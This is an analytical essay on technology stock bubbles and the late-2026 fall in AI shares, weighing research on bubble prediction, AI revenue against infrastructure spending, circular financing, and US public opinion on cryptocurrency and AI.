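This explains why a crash can follow a reasonable price, but not why prices would tend to fall, since the news should be good as often as it is bad. In a second paper, from 2009, Pástor and Veronesi explain why prices might fall even when a technology succeeds. At first only a few small companies use it, and their failure would hardly affect anyone else. As the whole economy adopts the technology, its problems affect everyone. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money, so they demand a higher return. If the required return rises from 8% to 11% while expected growth stays at 5%, a share that pays $1 falls from about $33 to $17. Pástor and Veronesi found support for this in the spread of American railways before the Civil War and of the internet in the 1990s.

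The uncertainty explanation is hard to test, because nobody can directly observe how uncertain investors were in 1999. When growth is close to the required return, small changes in the formula's assumptions can also justify very different prices. More importantly, uncertainty about the internet can't explain why Palm was worth more than the company that owned it, or why people paid for warrants that were certain to expire worthless. Bitcoin pays no dividends, so the formula can't value it.

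A crash does not prove that the earlier price was unreasonable. Most researchers identify bubbles by looking for a sharp rise and fall in price, so the historical record may include episodes in which the high price was reasonable at the time.

### How often does a sharp rise end in a crash?

The economist Eugene Fama has long argued that nobody can reliably identify bubbles in advance. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* by looking for every US industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled within two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases and defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years. By this definition, 21 of the 40 crashed, as did 53 of 107 in other countries.

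A crash is much less common in ordinary times. Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017) puts the probability at 14% for a randomly chosen two-year period. The risk rose with the size of the boom, from 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150 points.

Fama was right about average returns, though. The industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over the two years and the others gained 46%, so the average across all 40 was roughly zero, the same as for the overall market. Health stocks had doubled by April 1978 and then rose more than 65% a year for three years. Someone who sold every industry after it doubled would have avoided the dotcom crash but missed gains like these.

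Selling short would have been even riskier. In the 21 cases that did end in a crash, prices rose another 30% on average before peaking about six months later. A trader who sells a borrowed share at $100 and sees it reach $130 has to put up more cash as security or buy it back at a loss. The investor Julian Robertson refused to join the technology boom of the late 1990s, and clients withdrew billions from his fund. He closed it in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq index peaked.

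Early warnings can be almost useless to investors. The Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble* notes that Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in a speech in December 1996. Share prices roughly doubled over the next three years. When the S&P 500 reached its lowest point after the dot-com crash, in October 2002, it was still slightly higher than on the day of the speech.

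Greenwood and colleagues also found that, compared with other booms, those that crashed tended to have accelerating prices, increasing volatility, more new share issues, and larger gains at newer companies than at older ones. In the US data, fast sales growth did not distinguish the booms that crashed from those that didn't, so an industry's real success is not much protection against a crash.

Richardson (2018), in *Discussion of "Bubbles for Fama"*, doubts that these results are about bubbles. Industries whose prices had fallen sharply were also more likely to crash afterwards. Large moves in either direction may simply identify volatile industries, for which a 40% fall is not unusual. Greenwood and colleagues reply that the increase in risk is larger than past volatility alone would predict.

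Richardson's complaint about the sample is harder to answer. Several of the 40 cases overlap; the software, hardware and electronics booms of the late 1990s, for example, were part of the same event. There may be only about 20 independent cases, ten of which crashed, which is very few for comparing half a dozen possible warning signs. The roughly even odds of a crash are more reliable than any list of signs, especially since the international data give similar odds.

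### Which technologies attract bubbles?

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu et al., 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, rather than starting with price rises. It found bubbles in the shares of the companies behind 37 of them (73%). The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when it was highly visible as it went on sale, and when it could become more useful as related products and services developed.

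The sample contains only innovations that people later considered important and leaves out the many that came to nothing, so the 73% figure is not the chance that a new technology will produce a bubble. Sorescu and colleagues also define a bubble as a rapid rise in price followed by a decline, which would include the reasonable booms that Pástor and Veronesi describe.

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), the business historians Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compare 58 technologies to find out why some had bubbles and others did not. They emphasise four conditions:

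- **Uncertainty:** Nobody knows how the technology will make money, or which companies will.
- **Pure plays:** Investors can buy shares in companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology.
- **Novice investors:** Many buyers have little experience and find it easy to enter the market.
- **A shared story:** A simple account of the future leads many people to the same optimistic conclusion.

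The conditions help explain why blockchain had a bubble in tokens but not in shipping software. In 2017 a newcomer could buy a token with a phone, and the token's price depended on little except enthusiasm for blockchain. TradeLens was just as uncertain and had an ambitious story, but the public could not buy shares in it. Someone who believed in it could only buy shares in IBM or Maersk, and those share prices depended mainly on the companies' other businesses.

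Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions are more useful for comparing technologies than for predicting when a bubble will form. Almost every important technology is uncertain at first, and researchers haven't agreed on how many novice investors or how much enthusiasm makes a bubble likely. Goldfarb and Kirsch also judged each case knowing how it had ended, and a story may look more persuasive after a crash than it did at the time.

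### Does the press notice in time?

Enthusiasm usually does not turn into a bubble, at least for individual companies. According to the abstract of Stolborg and Greenwood's study in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025), the press rarely uses the word "bubble", even during a crash. Powell puts the share of articles using such words at less than 10%. Short sellers had borrowed and sold about 5% of the companies' shares near the peak, less than for the average company, and became more active only after prices had begun to fall.

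Klement points out in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* that articles treated Yahoo as a bubble about twice as often in 1997 and 1998 as when it burst. Journalists who had been wrong for two years may well have grown tired of repeating the warning. Yahoo was more typical than exceptions such as GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops whose shares soared in 2021 when small investors organised online. Journalists called GameStop a bubble at once.

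The press figures do not support Powell's conclusion that fewer warnings mean greater danger, because Stolborg and Greenwood looked only at shares that had crashed, 5,306 in all. Testing it would require comparing the coverage of these shares with that of shares that rose just as much but did not crash. They did make this comparison for analysts' forecasts, using expensive, fast-rising shares. When expected long-term earnings growth was one standard deviation higher, the probability of a crash rose from 67% to 75%. So extreme optimism is a modest warning sign, but about two thirds of those shares would have crashed anyway.

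People who recognise a bubble do not necessarily warn others. In 2004, Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found that hedge funds had bought heavily into technology shares during the dotcom boom and often sold particular shares before their prices collapsed. These funds helped keep prices high and had good reason not to voice their doubts.

### What bubbles leave behind

The economist Carlota Perez regards bubbles as a recurring part of technological change. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she identifies five revolutions since 1771, from mechanised cotton mills to computing. Each begins with an *installation* phase of two or three decades, in which investors rush to fund new companies and the networks the technology needs. This phase ends in a frenzy and a crash. Governments then change the rules, businesses learn how to use what investors have built, and the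 technology spreads widely in the *deployment* phase.

Britain's railway mania is the classic example. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850, while railway shares fell by around two thirds from their 1845 peak. Many shareholders were ruined, but the railways kept operating. Telecoms companies similarly laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than anyone needed, and the cheap capacity later helped online video and other services grow.

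Bankruptcy can even make infrastructure more useful. The satellite phone company Iridium spent about $5 billion on its network and went bankrupt in 1999, and new owners bought it for $25 million. To earn 10% a year on their money, the original investors needed annual profits of $500 million. The new owners needed only $2.5 million from the same satellites, so they could do well with far fewer customers.

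High share prices also make it cheaper for companies to raise money. If a company sells new shares equal to a tenth of its existing ones, it raises $100 million when it is worth $1 billion and $200 million when enthusiasm has doubled its value. Sorescu and colleagues found that companies usually raised new money during bubbles, and raised more when the bubbles were larger. Their shares also outperformed from the beginning to the end of the bubble, even after the fall. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018) therefore advises innovative companies to view such bubbles positively. People who bought near the top have less reason to do so, because the study measured returns from before the rise began.

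Perez's phases are difficult to test because they rest on only five revolutions, and the dates are flexible enough to fit events that might otherwise contradict the theory. For example, Perez later treated the dotcom crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008 as two parts of the same turning point. As with the hype cycle, a delay can't count against the theory if a recovery can always come later.

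The infrastructure argument can be right about particular cases without showing that a bubble did more good than harm. Britain would have built railways without a mania, though probably more slowly and with fewer competing lines. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) notes that American railway companies borrowed so heavily that their failures brought down a large New York bank and helped cause the panic of 1873. A fair comparison would weigh the benefit of having the lines earlier against the wasted lines, the ruined savers and the damage to other businesses. It should also include the canals that railways made redundant, because infrastructure is useful only if it lasts until people need it and nothing better has replaced it.

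Blockchain's booms left behind some useful software and the power connections that AI companies wanted, but also many failed token projects. Bitcoin miners' chips will not stay useful as long as railway lines did, because newer chips make them unprofitable within a few years.

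## Is AI in a speculative bubble?

Bitcoin miners' chips go out of date within a few years, and so do the far more expensive chips that AI companies are buying. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend about $765 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and $1.6 trillion a year by 2031 (Wang and Chen, 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*). If customers pay enough to cover this spending, high share prices may prove reasonable. If they don't, and shareholders are mostly hoping to sell to someone more optimistic, AI is in a speculative bubble. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but economists still disagree about whether AI is in a bubble. The evidence for one is stronger in some parts of the industry than across all of it.

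### Share prices in early December

AI shares peaked on 6 October. By 20 November, Nvidia had fallen 47.5% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had fallen 17.9%. Nvidia lost 14% and the Nasdaq 5.3% on that day alone.

Anthropic had gone public the day before at $83 a share. The shares reached $115.10 soon after trading opened but closed on 20 November at $88.91, Bomey reports. That was 23% below the peak of little more than a day earlier. The shares then recovered, rising 10.98% on 27 November and 15.86% on the next trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), a gain of 29% in two sessions. On 2 December they rose for the fifth session in a row and closed at a record, according to TMTPost's *美股收评：道指日线七连涨，Anthropic再创收盘新高，英伟达跌3%*, a Chinese market report.

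The Nasdaq recovered less, rebounding 8.23% by the end of November (The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026)). The index closed at 24,800 on 1 December (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026)). On 4 December it fell 2.36% to 24,187 (The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026)), about 12% below its level on 6 October and 7% above its November low.

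People had been warning of a bubble for at least a year. By December 2025, the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had raised the alarm, and even Sam Altman and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had acknowledged a bubble, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). The Nasdaq stood at about 23,000 when the Bank issued its warning in October 2025. Someone who sold then missed a rise of about 20%. They could have bought back at a slightly lower price at the low of November 2026, but if they stayed out, by 4 December they were about 5% worse off than someone who had held.

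### Nvidia's own troubles

Nvidia has problems that other AI companies don't share. On 8 November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials accuse of having ties to Chinese intelligence. Members of Congress from both parties attacked him over it at a hearing on 3 December. The SEC is examining the company's accounting, according to Reuters, and the shares fell steeply on 4 December after the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late.

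By a rough calculation, most of the wider fall came from companies other than Nvidia. If Nvidia made up 8% of the S&P 500 in early October, its 47.5% drop would have taken 3.8 percentage points off the index, which fell 11.6% by 20 November. The other companies must then have lost about 8.5% on average. The wider fall also appears to have begun before Huang's admission, since the Nasdaq's 3.8% loss in November implies that it was already about 8% below its peak by the end of October.

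Nvidia's scandal could still have hurt other companies' shares, because it supplies most of the industry and invests in much of it. But investors also had reasons to worry that had nothing to do with Huang:

- **Credit:** Investors can insure a company's debt against default through contracts called credit default swaps. The price of this insurance rose in November for Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres.
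- **Customers:** On 4 December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling behind its own revenue targets for the quarter. Oracle, which expects OpenAI to be one of its largest customers, fell to its lowest price in more than three years.
- **Politics:** Voters in November's elections backed pauses on building data centres.
- **Interest rates:** The US government was paying 5.08% to borrow for ten years on 2 December, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports.

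Interest rates matter most for companies whose profits lie far in the future. Higher rates would therefore have pulled AI shares down even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

### A bubble index built from The Economist

Economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge have tried to measure bubbles from what journalists write. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, and other press accounts describe roughly these steps:

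1. The researchers gathered about 796,000 articles that The Economist published between 1843 and 2013. A language model picked out some 468,000 that discussed financial markets in any depth.
2. The model scored each of these articles on several signs of a bubble, such as worries about high valuations or descriptions of investor mania, and on how intense the language was.
3. The researchers combined the scores into an index and compared it with 22 known bubbles in ten countries.
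4. They extended the index to September 2026 and fed it into three statistical models, which weight the scores differently and give the probability of a bubble.

One of the three models, a dynamic factor model, put the chance of an AI bubble at 97%, while the other two put it at about 40%. A dynamic factor model assumes that a hidden quantity, here the amount of speculation, makes many measurements move together, and it estimates that quantity from them. For the dotcom boom, it gave 94% according to Wilkins, or 92% according to Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency.

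The three estimates average 59%, but this average means little because all three use the same articles. The gap between 40% and 97% comes from statistical choices, and most headlines gave only the higher number. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out that none of these figures is the probability of an imminent crash. Yet London Business School's own article about the study, by Grotteria and Othen (2026), is titled *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*.

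The study's most useful finding may be that journalists often warn of crashes that don't come. On average, the coverage implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but one followed only 5.7% of the time, so the press overstated the risk by a factor of about 3.5. Marco Grotteria, one of the researchers, says that what matters is whether journalists are "warning louder than usual", and that they are doing so now. Sputnik reports that a crash followed whenever the index rose above 40–50%, but the study had only 22 bubbles to draw on, so there can't have been many such occasions.

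CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) reports that the index gave the right signal in 74% of bubble periods. To judge its warnings, an investor also needs to know how often it flags a bubble in normal times. If 100 out of 1,000 months fell in bubbles, the index would flag 74 of those 100. If it also flagged 10% of the 900 normal months, it would give 90 false alarms, and only 45% of its warnings would be right (74 ÷ 164). If it flagged 2% of the normal months, 80% would be right (74 ÷ 92).

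Hindsight is another possible weakness. A language model was trained on accounts of the 1929 crash, so it may detect more signs of danger in articles from 1928 than a reader at the time would have. This could make the index look better at spotting past bubbles than it would have been in practice. The index's reading for AI doesn't benefit from hindsight, so it may be less reliable than the historical readings.

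### Can revenue repay the spending?

Nvidia's sales are real and have grown very fast. In the quarter to April 2026, it sold $81.6 billion of products, 85% more than a year earlier and about eleven times as much as three years earlier. It raised its forecast again in November, shortly before its shares fell 14% in a day.

Nvidia's share price did not look extreme next to its profits. If the company keeps about 55% of its sales as profit, roughly its recent margin, its sales in the April quarter correspond to a profit of $180 billion a year. Nvidia was worth about $5.3 trillion at its October peak, or roughly 30 times that profit, and about 15 times by 20 November. In March 2000 the internet equipment maker Cisco traded at more than 100 times its profit.

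But Cisco's sales were also growing by more than 50% a year at the time. When its customers cut their spending in 2001, sales shrank, and the shares eventually lost over 80% of their value. The shares did not return to their 2000 price until December 2025, although Cisco stayed in business and the internet kept growing. Nvidia's profits likewise depend on how much a few companies keep spending on data centres, and those companies need paying customers of their own.

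The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The press had widely reported $70 billion in September, but according to Axios, that figure counted sales through OpenAI's partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company passes $20 to the model's developer, the developer can report revenue of $100 or $20. Either can be proper accounting, but comparing a figure calculated one way with a figure calculated the other way will show growth or decline that didn't happen.

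In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. A young company can sensibly do this if its customers stay and its costs per customer fall, but it has to keep finding investors in the meantime.

How much revenue would repay a year of spending on AI infrastructure? Take Goldman Sachs's $765 billion and assume that 60% goes on chips and other computing equipment and 40% on buildings and power supplies that last 20 years. Assume too that investors want a 10% return, and that electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue. An investment *C* that lasts *n* years then has to bring in this much cash each year:

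*C* × 0.10/(1 − 1.10^(−*n*))

For the buildings, that is $36 billion a year. The result for the chips depends on how long they remain useful:

| Chips last | Cash needed each year | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $221 billion | $368 billion |
| 5 years | $157 billion | $262 billion |
| 8 years | $122 billion | $203 billion |

If chips last five years, OpenAI's $50 billion is about a fifth of the revenue needed. Adding its cloud suppliers' AI revenue would count much of the same money twice, because OpenAI passes it on to them. The table covers only spending in 2026. If companies spent the same amount every year, by the fifth year they would need about $1.3 trillion of revenue a year, roughly a tenth of what American employers pay in wages and salaries.

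That is a lot, but not impossible if AI can do a good share of office work. OpenAI's revenue would pass $262 billion in about eighteen months if it kept tripling every year, but would never get there if it stayed as flat as it was in October and November. The calculation also leaves out revenue that AI brings in indirectly. For example, Meta and Google use AI to choose advertisements, so part of any increase in their advertising sales is a return on their data centres, though outsiders can't tell how much.

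### Debt and circular deals

If AI spending turns out to be excessive, the damage will depend on how much of the money was borrowed. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre with its own money and the site loses 30% of its value. The owners are $3 billion poorer, but nobody defaults. If they had put in $2 billion and borrowed the rest, they would lose all of it and the lenders would lose another $1 billion. The lenders might then refuse to lend even to sound projects.

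Large technology companies at first paid for data centres mainly out of their profits. *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, a January 2026 analysis by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, warns that a growing share of the money is borrowed, much of it through separate entities that keep the debt off the technology companies' balance sheets. In October 2025, for instance, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture with about $27 billion of financing for a data centre in Louisiana. The venture owns the site and Meta rents it, so an investor who looked only at the debt on Meta's balance sheet would miss most of this commitment.

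Some companies are now funding AI by selling shares instead of borrowing. Meta plans to raise nearly $98 billion this way. Existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company, but Meta won't have to repay the money even if its AI plans disappoint, which makes a chain of defaults less likely.

Suppliers have also been investing in their own customers. In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy millions of its chips. The next month, the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to a tenth of AMD's shares for almost nothing as OpenAI bought its chips. Fortune (2025) wrote that revenue and ownership were becoming harder to tell apart at a few influential companies. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, answered that sceptics were "thinking too small".

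Such a deal can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. At a 55% margin, the chip maker reports $5.5 billion of extra profit, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If investors expect this profit to recur every year and value it at 25 times the annual amount, the chip maker's market value rises by $137.5 billion.

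The investment may be reasonable, because the chip maker owns part of a start-up that may find customers and succeed. If the start-up fails, however, the chip maker loses both its stake and future sales. Around 2000, the equipment maker Lucent similarly lent heavily to telecoms start-ups so that they could buy its products. One of the largest, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001.

### A correction, a local bubble or a general one?

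Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that the economist and fund manager Owen Lamont now puts the chance of a bubble in US shares at 70%. Earlier in 2026, he had doubted there was one. Lamont looks for four signs: high valuations, a common belief that prices are too high but will keep rising, new money flowing in, and companies selling a lot of new shares. The last was missing in January, when American companies were still buying back far more shares than they sold. Lamont treats these sales as a warning because executives know their businesses better than outsiders do.

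By Lamont's measure, companies sold $2.4 trillion more in shares than they bought back in the year to 12 November. The rocket and AI company SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of this, because Lamont's method counts its full market value when it joined the stock market in June, not just the shares it sold. Without SpaceX, the figure is $192 billion. Lamont notes that issuance is 3.1% of the market's value, below the peaks of 2000 and 2021. That percentage appears to include SpaceX, since $2.4 trillion is 3.1% of about $77 trillion. The $192 billion is about 0.25% of the same total.

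The seven largest technology companies, though, have gone from buying back $144 billion of shares in the year to November 2024 to issuing a net $276 billion. Lamont isn't sure whether they are selling because shares are overpriced or because data centres are expensive, and says the market is "not absurdly overvalued". A successful Anthropic listing would make him more certain of a bubble. By that reasoning, Anthropic's record closing price in December is evidence for one.

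The investor Ruchir Sharma had reached a firmer conclusion in late 2025. He argued that AI already met four tests of a bubble (too much investment, high valuations, too many people owning the shares and too much debt), and that higher interest rates would probably end it. Rates rose in 2026, but the fall in share prices coincided with Nvidia's scandal and bad news about OpenAI, so it is only weak evidence that higher rates were the cause.

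Wang and Chen, writing in May 2026, think no single answer fits the whole industry. They call AI a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in highly valued private companies that build models, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centre projects. They think revenue and profits support the largest suppliers of AI equipment much better than they support these riskier groups.

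To find the overpriced parts, they propose comparing an asset's price *P* with an estimate *F* of what its future cash is worth:

residual exuberance = ln *P* − ln *F*

Suppose a model developer has a market value of $900 billion. If an analyst estimates its true value at $600 billion, the natural log of market value divided by estimated value is 0.41, which suggests the company is overpriced. If another analyst expects faster growth and estimates $1,200 billion, the result is −0.29, which suggests it is underpriced. Wang and Chen accept that a high number may only mean that the analyst has left something out, and they want to combine it with evidence on price patterns, sentiment and spending. They base their verdict mainly on a review of existing evidence and propose these tests for future work.

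Their distinction is sensible, but Nvidia's shareholders may still be at risk, because profits that look solid today could themselves be a product of the bubble. Nvidia sells its chips to cloud companies and data centre developers, whose customers include the model and application companies that Wang and Chen consider fragile. If investors stopped funding those companies, orders for chips would fall too.

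Other market watchers see an ordinary correction, which usually means a fall of more than 10% from a recent high. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the fund company Founder ETFs, told Axios on 20 November that the market was "selling first and asking questions later". On 1 December the technology analyst Luke Lango said sellers were "running out of ammunition", because bad headlines had stopped pushing prices to new lows. Prices fell again that week but stayed above the November low. Fund managers were more cautious. In Bank of America's November survey, the share holding more technology stock than usual, minus the share holding less, dropped from 37% to 12%, the largest one-month fall since 2006.

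A correction can look the same as the start of a crash for months. The Nasdaq fell about 24% between December 2024 and April 2025, a larger fall than the one it had suffered by 20 November 2026, and was back at a record by the end of June 2025. After its peak in March 2000, it rallied strongly several times but still lost 78% in total.

### Falling prices and working technology

Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, the day Nvidia lost 14% and Anthropic 8.5%. Investors who sold that day were judging future profits, interest rates and a scandal, none of which affects whether a proof is correct.

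A fall in a company's share price may reveal little about its technology, as Nvidia's history shows. Its shares lost about two thirds of their value between November 2021 and October 2022, partly because cryptocurrency miners and video game players were buying fewer chips. ChatGPT came out the next month, and by October 2025 the shares had risen about eighteenfold from their low. Investors in 2022 could see that existing customers were buying less, but had little idea of the demand to come. Investors in 2026 may be overestimating future demand, or underestimating it again.

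Investors can also lose money because AI succeeds. EconoFact distinguishes between a boom that collapses because people overbuilt and one in which the technology brings real gains but companies can't turn them into enough profit. The steep fall in the price of a given level of AI ability, for example, has been very good for users. If a model saves a law firm $100 of work and competition pushes the model's price down to $1, the firm keeps $99 of the benefit. The developer then has to sell the model for a very large number of such tasks to pay for its chips before they go out of date.

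## Does hype make the public sceptical?

Most people trade neither AI shares nor tokens, so surveys and local votes are a better guide to public opinion than share sales. In the United States, where several surveys have run for years, most people distrust cryptocurrency and many worry about AI. They doubt that cryptocurrency is safe, whereas they mostly expect AI to keep getting more powerful and dislike where it is heading. Hype may have contributed to both attitudes, but there is little direct evidence that it did.

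### Confidence in cryptocurrency

In February 2024, 63% of Americans had little or no confidence that current ways to invest in, trade or use cryptocurrencies were reliable and safe, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans aren't confident in the safety and reliability of cryptocurrency* (2024). Only 5% were extremely or very confident. Pew had found much the same in March 2023, a few months after the exchange FTX collapsed. Bitcoin's price rose by more than half between the two surveys, but confidence did not recover.

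Use has hardly grown either. Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 Americans have used crypto; Republicans’ use has ticked* reports that 19% of US adults had ever used or invested in cryptocurrency in January 2026, compared with 16% in 2021.

The polling company Gallup has a longer series for investors, meaning adults with at least $10,000 in shares, bonds or funds. Gallup's *Cryptocurrency Still Has Limited Main Street Appeal* reports that the share who said they would never own cryptocurrency was 72% in 2018, 58% in 2021 and 64% in June 2025. In May 2018, Gallup found that three in four investors who had heard of bitcoin called it "very risky". About 60% of investors said this of cryptocurrency in 2021 and 64% in 2025. The questions changed slightly, so small differences mean little. But investors' opinions seem to have followed the price. They were most sceptical just after the 2017 boom,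 less so during the next one, and somewhat more so again after the crash of 2022.

In a more recent poll of 1,000 voters in May 2026, 52% agreed that cryptocurrency was more than a passing fad, but 60% expected it to be mostly bad for the economy, according to a reposted account of the survey by CoinDesk (2026).

### Attitudes to AI

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the answers, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, beside the share of adults who had used ChatGPT, from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

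| Year | More concerned | More excited | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | Not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | Not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Almost all the increase in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release. The overall figure has barely changed since, but between 2023 and June 2026 the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

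Polls from later in 2026 offer some evidence that opinion has worsened. In September, the polling group Navigator Research found that AI's favourability had dropped sharply since December, although most people said they used AI at least once a day (Boudreau (2026), *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*). In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), but this was hardly a change from the 63% Pew found in February with a similar question.

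Many people find AI useful and still expect it to do harm. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% a positive one. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect harm, although Gottfried and colleagues note that they stand out for using AI. Cryptocurrency shows the reverse pattern, with users much more confident than non-users.

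AI specialists are more hopeful than the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed the general public and about a thousand experts who had been authors or speakers at AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts know more about AI, but most of them also earn their living from it. The two groups nearly agreed about AI companies. More than half of each had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, so it is hard to dismiss the public's distrust of them as ignorance.

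### What experiments show

Hype can cause distrust through disappointment only if people hear a claim, believe it, notice it has failed and then blame the technology as well as the company that made the claim. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, mostly in short experiments.

The closest test is *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), by Khadpe and colleagues at Stanford. They asked 260 people to plan a trip with what appeared to be a chatbot. A hidden person wrote the replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the chatbot to each participant. Some descriptions suggested high competence, like a trained professional's, and others low competence, like a toddler's. After using it, people who had expected little rated it more highly, and were more willing to use it again, than those who had expected a lot. In a separate test, though,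 people choosing which chatbot to try preferred the ones that sounded competent. A company may therefore gain its first customers by exaggerating and then lose some of them because they expected too much.

Modest claims can also make scientists more credible. In 2008, Jakob Jensen gave 601 students different versions of news articles about cancer research. The students trusted the scientists more when the article said the scientists themselves had pointed out their study's limitations. But van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that giving a range around a statistic, such as an unemployment figure, slightly reduced trust in the number.

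People can lose trust in a field when they learn that its claims have failed. In *No Replication, No Trust?*, Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020) told people that many published findings in psychology had not held up when other researchers repeated the studies. This lowered trust in the whole field, and explaining psychologists' reforms did not restore it. But the participants heard about the failures from the researchers. Most Americans have probably never heard the prediction that blockchain would store 10% of world GDP, so its failure can't have disappointed them.

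None of these experiments shows that years of promotion have made the public distrust AI or blockchain. A good test would follow the same people for several years and record which claims they heard and believed, and how their trust changed. Nobody appears to have published such a study for either technology. Comparisons between countries also suggest that exposure to hype alone doesn't explain distrust. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones, although the same companies promote it in both.

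### Other explanations

People who lost money on cryptocurrency have a reason to distrust it, but there are too few of them to explain the distrust found in surveys. By 2023, about 17% of adults had used it, and 19% of those users said it had hurt their finances, which is about 3% of all adults (0.17 × 0.19). Users are also less sceptical than non-users. In 2024, 39% of people who had invested lacked confidence in cryptocurrency, compared with 82% of those who knew about it but had not invested. However, people who trusted it in the first place were more likely to buy.

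Many more people hear about a fraud than are defrauded. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) found in *Trust Busting* that after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed in 2008, people in places with closer ties to the victims withdrew money from other investment advisers and put more into banks. This is better causal evidence than anyone has for the effects of hype, because exposure to the fraud varied greatly from place to place. The collapse of FTX could well have had a similar effect on trust in cryptocurrency. Hype is partly responsible if a promoter's exaggerations help a fraud to grow, but people are reacting to the theft.

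Concern about AI seems to have risen early on because many people believed what they heard AI might do, rather than because a product disappointed them. Concern rose by 14 percentage points between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, when only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT. Disappointment could account for that rise only if nearly four in five users had become more concerned than excited. Hype may therefore cause worry without causing disbelief.

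Jobs are a large part of this worry. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Pew does not report how many were responding to companies' forecasts and how many to layoffs or their own search for work.

Distrust of technology companies is older than the AI boom. In Gallup's yearly surveys, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies fell from 32% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Pew's surveys suggest that privacy is one reason, since 71% of adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure. People who already distrusted these companies because of social media could distrust their chatbots without any new exaggeration.

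### The data centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on whether to allow or restrict the data centres that AI companies need. Voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests, according to the election reference site Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and several milder restrictions. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of certain developments, including data centres.

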